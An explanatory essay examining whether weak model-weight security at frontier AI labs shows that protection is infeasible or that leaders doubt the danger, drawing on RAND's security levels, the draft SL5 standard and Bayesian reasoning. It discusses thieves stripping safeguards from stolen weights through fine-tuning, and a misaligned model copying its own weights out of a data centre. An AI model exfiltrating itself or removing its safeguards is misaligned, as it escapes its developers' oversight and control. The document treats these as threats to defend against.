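# Does weak security at AI labs show that protection is infeasible, or that developers do not believe in the danger?

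## What are model weights, and what would protecting them mean?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer produces them through training, in which software processes a very large body of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. When someone types a question, a computer calculates the answer from the question and the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the wider term "parameters" for all the numbers a model learns during training, but in discussions of security, "weights" usually covers all of them.

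Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leading developers warn that their models may become catastrophically dangerous, but by their own account they do not protect the weights against the strongest state attackers. For instance, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and aims their security measures mainly at less capable attackers. Some observers attribute this gap to the difficulty of the task, which may be beyond any private firm. Others suspect that developers who believed their own warnings would have spent far more on security. Choosing between these views requires some idea of what a thief would gain from the weights and what it would take to prevent the theft.

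### Why a copied model escapes most safeguards

Training a model is expensive, but running a finished one is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a piece of a word. At that price, $1 million buys about 200 billion tokens, or roughly 150 billion words. The figures are old, but they show how much a thief saves by paying only to run the model and not to train it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights themselves.

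Some of the safeguards on a commercial model are outside the model itself. Customers reach the model through an online interface, where the developer can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. Someone who stole a model's weights could do the same, because these safeguards are not part of the weights.

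Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, can undo this. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. It also cites recent evidence suggesting that a developer can prevent misuse more robustly by leaving harmful topics out of the original training data, presumably because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never acquired. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore seems right to say that access to the weights allows the removal of "most safeguards", rather than all.

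The developer also cannot take back, correct or switch off a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### Why theft matters to someone who fears catastrophe

Any company would want to protect an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who expects AI to become catastrophically dangerous has further reasons to protect model weights, and some of those reasons call for stronger protection than others.

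Misuse is the most obvious danger. A model without safeguards might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. But the people who would gain most from such help are often not the people who could steal the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for handling dangerous capabilities, applies this reasoning to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: actors with low to medium resources would get the most help, and they are unlikely to be able to mount a theft on the scale of an organised criminal group. A state that can steal frontier weights will usually have weapons laboratories of its own. So misuse alone is a clearer reason for good security than for security against the strongest states. The argument changes if the thief passes the model on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility that an adversary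 could strip the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale.

Theft could also speed up the race between developers, because a rival who acquires the leader's model no longer has to catch up, and both sides then have more reason to hurry. The danger grows if the model can do AI research. Google argues that unrestricted access to such a model could help a thief progress to more powerful ones, and that the result could be catastrophic if the model can replace whole research teams. But at the earlier stage, when AI only accelerates research, Google says much of the speedup will probably come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, which a thief does not get along with the weights.

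Theft of the weights also removes a developer's lead over its rivals. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival could in principle spend up to six months on testing and safety research and still be first. Losing that lead is more worrying if the developer was likely to use the time for safety.

The harm from a theft also depends on how long the developer's lead is. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That looks high for a single theft under present conditions. According to the Singapore Consensus, advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. A thief who could not steal the next model as well would probably fall behind again. But a few months may matter a great deal if AI systems come to do most of the research.

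A rival might steal the techniques and know-how behind AI progress as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the two. A weight file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability". A training technique gives no working model, but a rival with enough computing power and engineers can use it in every model it builds afterwards. Among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. Some techniques could be explained in a short conversation, whereas weights fill very large files that a developer can keep in a few places. Sending a one-terabyte file through a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days. Weights are therefore easier to defend than techniques, but a developer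 that guarded its weights perfectly could still lose its lead if a rival stole its techniques.

Even without rivals, people who fear that AI systems will escape control would have a reason to want strong security, because a model that pursued its own aims might try to copy its weights out of the data centre. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat such a model as a distinct form of insider threat (an insider is someone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor). They expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states.

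### RAND's five security levels

How secure a system is depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 study therefore sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Google and the SL5 standard both use the scale.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
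|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with access | Up to $1 million (much less for an insider) |
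| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

SL5 assumes a much stronger attacker than SL4, with a hundred times the budget and a focus on this target above nearly all others. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations could each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, while only a handful of operations reach the SL5 level. RAND was also less confident about the protection SL5 provides. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attacker, or most of the attacker's operations. For SL5, RAND wrote only that one could plausibly claim that the system stops most of them.

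Each level is a goal, and RAND drew up a benchmark for each, a list of measures that should roughly achieve it. RAND warned that these lists are not a complete standard. The benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, strong log-ins, encryption and guarded data centres. At SL3, a developer has to keep the weights in a few places, let staff work with them only through interfaces that make copying hard, and monitor its own staff. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware. At SL5, eight independent layers of defence protect the weights, which stay on a completely isolated network except where the developer needs them to serve users.

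A developer cannot make up for a gap in one defense by strengthening another, because secure software, for example, does not protect against an employee who has taken a bribe. RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, ranging from software flaws and stolen credentials to bribery, physical entry and tampering with suppliers' products.

The upper half of the scale is less well supported than the lower half. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state attacker, the kind in the table's last row. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the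 top state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Three meanings of "infeasible"

People who say it is infeasible to protect model weights from the most capable states may mean that nobody can do it today, that a company cannot do it without government help, or that a company cannot do it while developing at a competitive speed. Each claim needs different evidence and excuses a developer to a different degree.

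RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. If that is still true, a developer's failure to reach SL5 is weak evidence of whether it believes in the danger. But RAND left measures that would need novel research off its SL5 list, so the obstacle it had in mind was largely equipment and organisation that someone still had to build. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft standard, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare. SL5 may therefore be out of reach today partly because developers and governments did not start earlier.

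The claim that a firm cannot reach SL5 without the state is more about the state's powers than about technology. Governments can investigate job applicants in ways that companies cannot, and they have secret knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate. In her talk *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart, one of the task force's leaders, said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together. Her group's draft describes what the group considers the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but leaves open whether that would be enough. Even if it would not, the claim applies only to the top of the scale and does not excuse a developer for falling short of SL3.

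The third claim, about competitive speed, concerns what a firm would have to give up for stronger security. RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more sacrifice of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that required the largest sacrifices. Thiergart said that dividing information among staff as strictly as most US insider-threat programmes do would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". Google also counts "costs to innovation" against higher levels of security. It is physically possible for a firm to accept these losses by working more slowly, giving fewer people access to the weights or selling less. A firm might have a respectable reason to refuse, because a less careful rival would take the lead if it accepted them, but refusing is still a choice and the firm should describe it as one.

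In practice the claims are hard to separate, because some of the apparent limits of technology result from how developers do business. RAND's doubts were specifically about systems connected to the internet, and developers keep that connection because they sell access to their models online. Protecting the most dangerous model would be technically easier for a developer willing to keep it offline.

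### Three explanations of weak security

The infeasibility explanation is that security is weak because a private firm cannot reach the needed level without government help. The disbelief explanation is that the firm's leaders do not really believe that their models are, or will soon be, dangerous. The cost explanation is that the leaders believe in the danger but will not accept the delay and expense of strong security while their rivals continue.

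All of them can be true of one company at once. It might be unable to reach SL5 alone and unwilling to pay for SL4, while its leaders disagree about how near the danger is. Belief in the danger also comes in degrees. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent may accept security measures that a sceptic would refuse, but still refuse measures that a colleague who thought catastrophe likely would accept at once.

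## What can weak security reveal about what a developer believes?

Outsiders can't directly observe what a company's leaders believe, so people who doubt the leaders' sincerity point to what the company does. They argue that anyone who truly expected their models to become catastrophically dangerous would protect them against the most capable thieves. Because developers don't protect their models that well, they conclude that the leaders must not expect such danger.

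The same reasoning comes up in a wider public debate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a widely read post, and many people learned for the first time that AI researchers routinely share estimates of the chance of human extinction. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Axios gave the public's question as "Why are we racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us?", and one possible answer is that the builders do not believe it.

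Weak security does not prove that a developer doubts the danger, because a developer who sincerely believes in it may find protection infeasible or too costly. It can still be evidence of doubt, and the strength of that evidence depends on which measures are missing and what else could explain their absence.

### Aschenbrenner charges negligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known criticism of security at AI companies. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, until OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. On 4 June that year he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at or above human level. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) thought that the essay's predictions of when AGI would arrive depended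 on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The essay's chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, depends less on those assumptions.

Aschenbrenner claimed that American AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should have compared it with that of national defence projects. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or separation between teams. He also read Google DeepMind's own safety framework as an admission by the company that its security was at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

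Aschenbrenner wrote that the companies believe they are building the most powerful weapon America has ever had, but "do not treat it as such." He called this a "mental dissonance" and did not conclude that the leaders were insincere. When he raised security with people at the companies, they agreed that they would all end up working in a bunker, and smirked. But when security required a hard choice, "startup attitudes and commercial interests" came first. He inferred that they believe in AGI partly from their conduct, since he thought their reported plans for $7 trillion of chip-building made sense only for people who did. Spending of that kind shows confidence that AI will be powerful, but not that anyone fears it.

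His account of why the companies neglect security is close to the cost explanation. He argued that a measure that slows one company by 10% may hurt it in competition, although the United States would be better off if every company accepted the same slowdown. He also accepted part of the infeasibility explanation. He thought companies could easily copy the practices of secretive hedge funds, or protect their research as well as Google protects customer data, but could stop the most capable states only with government help. He therefore blamed the companies mainly for skipping the easy measures.

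The chapter's evidence is uneven. Aschenbrenner had seen one company from the inside, but he also relied on rumours and talk at parties in San Francisco. He was also writing to alarm his readers. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders still cannot tell whether he was right.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar comparison in March 2024, in a quarrel with another investor, Vinod Khosla, who had likened AI to the Manhattan Project and defended OpenAI's growing secrecy. If the comparison held, Andreessen wrote in posts quoted by Fortune (2024), one would expect strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He was attacking closed development of AI, though his posts can look like an argument that Khosla's side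 did not believe its own analogy. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he said the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately, then explained that he did not want this. He acknowledged that his most alarming claim, that China was downloading the companies' research every night, was an assumption.

### Few people charge disbelief

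The stronger charge, that leaders do not really believe their own warnings, is rarer and seldom based on security. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, come closest to making it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they suggest that AI engineers and chief executives "don't really quite believe what they're saying. Not in a deep way."

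Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish what people say in public from what they tell themselves in private, and both from what they actually expect to happen. An executive might sincerely accept the case for danger and still not expect his friends to die of it the way he expects traffic when he crosses a road. Such a person is not lying, which makes the disbelief explanation harder to test. The evidence is mainly the tone people take when they discuss the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10 and 25 per cent, and then stressed the 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything would go fine. For comparison, they note that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

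They present this as a guess and mention other explanations, which are the race between companies, founders' optimism, and a working culture in which talk of extinction has become normal. Any of these could make someone who did believe in the danger seem just as calm. Even if executives were insincere, that would not make the technology safe. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from the same collection, points out that anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to study AI.

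Another accusation is that the warnings are too vague to express a belief at all. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of acknowledging risks to win over worried audiences "while making no concrete commitments". If so, the warnings are weak evidence of what the companies believe, and any judgment about their beliefs has to rely more on their conduct.

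Others think the leaders are sincere. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that it is "demonstrably false" to call the extinction warnings a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had raised the same concerns long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That shows the companies did not invent the warnings, though their leaders could still repeat them without believing them. In the same testimony, published on openparliament.ca, Krueger described the chief executives as scared of what they are building and desperate for something to defuse the race, but generally convinced that nothing can.

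The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses the idea of superintelligence in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. But after talking to people connected to the AI companies, he has come to think that "their commitment to futurist ideas" drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, carelessness may even result from a belief that AI will transform the world, because people who believe this are in a hurry to build it.

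### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change an observer's confidence. Let B be the claim that a company's leaders believe in the danger, D the claim that they do not, and E something that the company has done or failed to do. Then:

P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / [P(E | B) × P(B) + P(E | D) × P(D)]

P(B) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to B before learning E. P(E | B) is the probability of the conduct if the leaders believe in the danger, and P(E | D) is its probability if they do not. P(B | E) is the observer's new probability that they believe in it. If the conduct is equally likely either way, the observer learns nothing about belief from it, however alarming it is.

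The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They start from a prior of 50%.

| What the observer learns | Probability if leaders believe | Probability if they do not | New probability that they believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company lacks SL5 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 49.5% |
| The company skips affordable measures | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |
| The same, but competition leads more believers to skip them | 0.6 | 0.7 | 46% |

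A company's lack of SL5 barely changes the observer's estimate of whether its leaders believe in the danger. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible, so almost any company would lack it, whatever its leaders thought. The probability that a sincere company would lack SL5 is set at 0.98 rather than 1 because such a company might have found a way to reach it.

An observer learns much more when a company skips affordable measures, the ones it could take with its own staff and money. Believers contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and sceptics 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the probability that the company believes in the danger is 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%. Competition removes most of this effect, because it gives believers a reason to behave like sceptics. The third row somewhat overstates the probability that the company believes, since competition would tempt sceptics to skip measures too. If their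 figure rose from 0.7 to 0.85, the probability would be 41%.

Outsiders can seldom see for themselves whether a company has skipped security measures. AI Lab Watch, a project that assesses the safety practices of AI companies, points out that a company cannot easily demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to. An observer is more likely to hear a complaint from a critic. Suppose that critics complain of skipped measures 90% of the time when a company has skipped them and 30% of the time when it has not. With the figures from the second row, a complaint lowers the observer's probability that the developer believes in the danger to 40%, while knowing for certain that the company had skipped measures would lower it to 30%.

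The observer's prior also matters a good deal. Someone who was 90% confident that a company believed in the danger would still be 79% confident after learning that it had skipped affordable measures, while someone who started at 20% would fall to about 10%. An observer could base a prior partly on what leaders said before they had a product to sell. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But Yudkowsky and Soares, who quote him, suspect that such talk could already attract money in 2015.

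What weak security reveals also depends on exactly what the leaders are supposed to believe. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, create biological weapons. That belief alone is not yet a reason to insist on SL5.

Even severe critics of lab security have conceded that the strongest protections could wait. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, and AI Lab Watch wrote that strong security "isn't yet necessary". Both were writing about weaker models than today's, and both added that strong security takes years to build. A developer's failure to prepare for stronger security is therefore better evidence that it does not believe in the danger than weak security at a given moment is.

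A company's conduct is an imperfect guide to what its leaders believe. In a LessWrong discussion, *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, one participant called it "insane", though not surprising, that most people at the AI companies apparently do not take their leaders' extinction warnings seriously. Another replied that this is normal, because leaders find it very hard to make employees believe particular things. Good security depends on the daily habits of a large staff, so a company could have weak security even if its chief executive believes in the danger.

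### Other reasons to guard weights, or not to

Model weights are valuable even to someone who thinks they are harmless. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, called them "extremely valuable IP" in a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5.

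Ordinary good security is therefore poor evidence that a developer believes in catastrophic danger. In the example, suppose that the wish to protect valuable property lowers a sceptical company's chance of skipping affordable measures from 0.7 to 0.4. If a company skips them, the observer's probability that it believes in the danger then falls only to 43%. If it takes them, that probability rises only to 54%, instead of the 70% it would reach without the commercial motive. Measures that a company could afford but could not justify by profit alone are better evidence of what it believes. If a company neglects even the protection that its shareholders would want, haste or incompetence is a more likely cause than disbelief.

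A leader may also fear a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, which could do great harm without being stolen. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends securing model weights against theft, but recommends better monitoring, control and alignment measures against misaligned systems. Security work and these measures compete for the same people and time. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong essay, argues that security strong enough to keep out state attackers would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities research.

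Suppose, again only for illustration, that a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks that one in ten such catastrophes would depend on stolen weights. Perfect security at every company could then remove at most two percentage points of risk, and one company's security would remove less. If the leader thinks that the same effort spent on alignment would remove three points, preventing theft is the lower priority. A two-point risk of catastrophe is still far too large to justify neglecting security measures that take little effort. But the leader could refuse measures that would delay alignment research without contradicting their belief in the danger.

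This excuse does not cover every security measure, because some work against both dangers. Aschenbrenner called security the "first line of defense" against misaligned systems, and thought that developers should first build and test a dangerous system on an isolated cluster of computers. So a leader who mainly fears misaligned AI still has a reason to want such a cluster.

Some people who take catastrophe seriously doubt that better security would reduce the risk. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that a lead is worth more if rivals cannot steal it, so companies and states may race harder to win one. Jordan, in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, imagines the opposite extreme, in which anyone can steal any model, so hardly anyone has a reason to pay for training one. Neither piece shows that the effect would be large, and the first does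 not claim that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also has doubts about giving weight security priority. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects to treating AI as a matter of national security, arguing that this makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Someone who held one of these views might neglect security against states and still be very afraid of AI.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

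Political scientists face a similar problem when judging a government's intentions, and they look for costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or breaks its word. A sender can make a public promise that would be damaging to break, spend money up front, or take on a continuing cost.

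Expensive security does not by itself show that a developer believes in the danger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that an aggressive state could feign restraint and wait if it expected to gain enough in the end. Similarly, a company that did not believe in the danger might still pay for impressive security if a reputation for caution brought in customers. Security spending therefore distinguishes believers from sceptics only if sceptics would not find it worthwhile. Patell and Guest also note that a state's intentions change when different people take charge or when the same people change their aims. Companies change in these ways too, so older conduct is weaker evidence of what they believe now.

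Four kinds of conduct seem most useful for telling the explanations apart.

| Conduct | Infeasibility explanation | Cost explanation | Disbelief explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable measures | The company takes them | It takes those that do not slow it much | It takes those that protect its profits |
| Delay for the sake of security | It accepts delay that would buy real protection | It accepts delay only if rivals do too | It refuses, unless customers or regulators insist |
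| Disclosure of gaps | It says what it cannot do and what help it needs | It says what it has chosen not to do, if it is candid | It has little reason to mention them |
| Binding rules | It asks mainly for government help | It wants rules that bind its rivals equally | It resists costly rules, unless they hurt its rivals more |

The clearest prediction of the infeasibility explanation is that a company whose security falls short only because the last stage is impossible will have completed the earlier, affordable stages. If it has not, infeasibility cannot be the whole explanation, though the company's leaders may still believe in the danger.

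If a company delays a model to improve security, that is strong evidence that it believes in the danger, because it gives up the time it needs most in a race. Refusing to delay is much weaker evidence of disbelief, since a company that believes in the danger but fears falling behind would also refuse. Companies also postpone models for ordinary technical reasons, so a delay is stronger evidence if the company said beforehand which security measures it would wait for, and then waited.

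Disclosure is a smaller sacrifice, but a company can make it alone and immediately. AI Lab Watch proposes that companies state what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors, admit when they fall short of it, and loudly call for all frontier developers to improve together. It expects they would name SL5 for AI that made their employees about ten times faster, and thinks they are not on track to reach it. A company that doubted the danger would gain little from publishing a standard it was going to miss. Silence is harder to interpret, because a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, though naming only the class of attacker the company cannot stop would reveal much less.

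A developer's support for binding rules is the best evidence of whether its security is weak because of the cost or because its leaders do not believe in the danger. A leader who believes in the danger but fears losing ground should welcome a law that makes every rival pay for the same security, whereas a leader who does not believe in it would see mainly the expense. But a company risks little by calling for regulation in general terms, and a large company may like rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. Leaders who stay silent may also believe in the danger but have decided that nothing can defuse the race, which Krueger thinks is generally the case. The most informative case is a company that supports a specific duty that would be expensive for itself, such as independent inspection of its security, and still supports it when the law is about to pass.

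## Why might a private firm be unable to stop a top state attacker?

The infeasibility explanation depends on the claim that some of what a developer needs against the most capable states does not exist yet or exists only inside governments. People who make this claim can cite RAND, which wrote in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach for the time being and that a developer will likely need help from the national security community to put all SL5 measures in place. Both statements are judgements by researchers who consulted many experts, rather than results of a calculation, so it matters whom they asked and how.

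### How RAND reached its judgement

Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were information security specialists from the national security side of government. The rest came from the security industry, had previously worked at frontier developers, or studied insider threats.

The researchers used the interviews and published sources to list 38 ways to steal weights. They included a method if they found someone had used it in a real attack, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real but secret cases. The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. The researchers generally assigned a defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the method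 it counters. Based on these scores, eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, which is one reason SL4 and SL5 include measures that most companies never consider.

The scores are rough averages of opinion. Experts differed especially over two techniques: reading data from a machine's stray signals, such as radio emissions, and attacking with a large stock of software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND warned that its assessments may underestimate the threat, partly because attackers keep inventing new methods. The government specialists had presumably seen more state attacks than the company employees, and they had no motive to make SL5 sound impossible, as the employees might have had.

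According to RAND, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its own operations. States can also reuse their tools. A state that already has an unknown flaw in a web browser can use it again for far less than the $500,000 a company might expect an attacker to pay for one. The company therefore cannot count on being too expensive to attack.

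### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 go well beyond ordinary practice, and these are some of the main additions.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, and no back-up route for recovering encryption keys |
| Using the weights | Chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory, where such chips exist | Constant response times and added noise, so that timing and emissions reveal as little as possible |
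| Buildings | More guards, a log of every entry, no personal devices near the system | Supervision of everyone inside, and protection equal to that of top-secret US intelligence |
| Suppliers | Only approved software runs, and auditors check the code in devices | Software and hardware only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source |
| People | Occasional integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
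| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

The layers matter because a top state will probably get through some of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer. A single attempt then defeats four layers with probability (1/2)⁴, about 6%, and eight layers with probability (1/2)⁸, about 0.4%. Over ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one success is 48% against four layers (1 − (1 − 1/16)¹⁰) and about 4% against eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. An employee who can bypass four of the eight layers raises the risk to that of a four-layer system, and a flaw in a chip that several layers rely on raises it in the same way.

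Some of the equipment in the table was not for sale when RAND wrote its report. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the next step should be confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and lets only verified code read it. They thought this was feasible in the near term, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with frontier models. RAND also recommended developing a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores encryption keys. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still treated hardware that enforces the protection of weights as a research topic.

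### What money can buy and what only a state can supply

Two later documents are more specific about who would have to do the work. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published in 2025 by Nevo, who had led the RAND study, proposed a national programme of two to three years, coordinated by the White House. The programme would cover hardware, software, personnel, and facilities, along with support for all four, such as threat intelligence. Its aim was to have the tools ready in case they became necessary, and Nevo did not ask the government to impose SL5 at once.

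The draft SL5 standard followed in March 2026, with 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains. Because the draft covers only work that has to start years ahead, Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to add most of the controls that high-security systems already use. Once the preparations are finished, a developer should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. People from several developers took part, including the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head of information security at Anthropic, though taking part did not commit them to endorsing the draft.

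Read together, the documents suggest the following division.

| Area | What a company could get with money and time | What only a state can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Shielded and guarded buildings, isolated networks | Official accreditation, and encryption devices reserved for governments and their contractors |
| Hardware | Security features in new chips, if it asks early enough | Protective technology that the government has kept to itself, and access to its trusted chip suppliers |
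| Software | Audits, rewriting, mathematical proofs, simpler systems | Secret knowledge of flaws |
| Personnel | Background checks, interviews, monitoring within the law | Government records and investigations, security clearances, new legal powers |
| Threats and testing | Commercial intelligence, hired testers, former officials | Classified warnings, counterintelligence, rehearsals with real state techniques |

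### Buildings and networks

Thiergart and colleagues propose moving all work on the most dangerous models to a network with no outside connection. Developers would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how much data can leave per second, so that even an undetected thief could not get the weights out quickly enough to be useful.

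The cap helps only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Suppose a weight file is one terabyte and each token of text takes four bytes. At a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than three years to copy the file, but the limit would also allow only 2,500 tokens a second, enough for 50 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would be enough for 5,000 copies, but the thief would have the file in less than twelve days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by processing results inside the enclave and discarding, for instance, the model's intermediate reasoning. A research group could live with such a limit much more easily than a company with millions of customers, which may be why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about it. Some thought it extremely useful and hardly disruptive to legitimate work,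 while others thought it useless and very harmful to that work.

Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the rules that US intelligence agencies follow for rooms where they handle especially sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Shielded racks around the machines that hold the weights cut the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold. A private company could hire builders to do all this, but it could not get a government inspector to approve the result. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that gives meaningful assurance.

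Links between buildings raise a similar difficulty. The US National Security Agency (NSA) certifies a class of encryption device, called Type 1, that only the government and its contractors can get. The draft instead calls for at least two commercial devices from different makers, used in series. Because the draft treats it as uncertain whether any long-distance link could withstand a top state attacker, it allows large transfers between enclaves only on encrypted physical media, such as disks. This restriction may rule out training one model across several sites.

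Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a priority operation by a top state. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilot centres that could run finished models but not train them. The government would then own full-scale centres, which companies would help to operate, at a cost of "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo doesn't break down this figure, but it presumably includes the data centres themselves, which developers would want anyway, so the extra cost of security would be smaller.

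Nevo thought that an SL5 data centre was unlikely to appear without government support, but the reasons given for weak investment in security are mainly economic. Companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. These reasons support the cost explanation because they show why firms might not build such a centre, but they don't show that firms would be unable to build one.

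### Chips and software

Even if a developer encrypts its weights in storage, a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI chips that control access to their own memory, so that even an attacker who controls the surrounding computer cannot read it. Current chips do not meet this standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection depends on the computer's main processor, and makers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights.

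Engineers may be able to close these gaps. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that protects the data without requiring trust in the main processor. But such features take years to develop, and a chip maker has to include them before it sends the design to the factory. An AI developer that waits until a chip is on sale is too late to influence its design.

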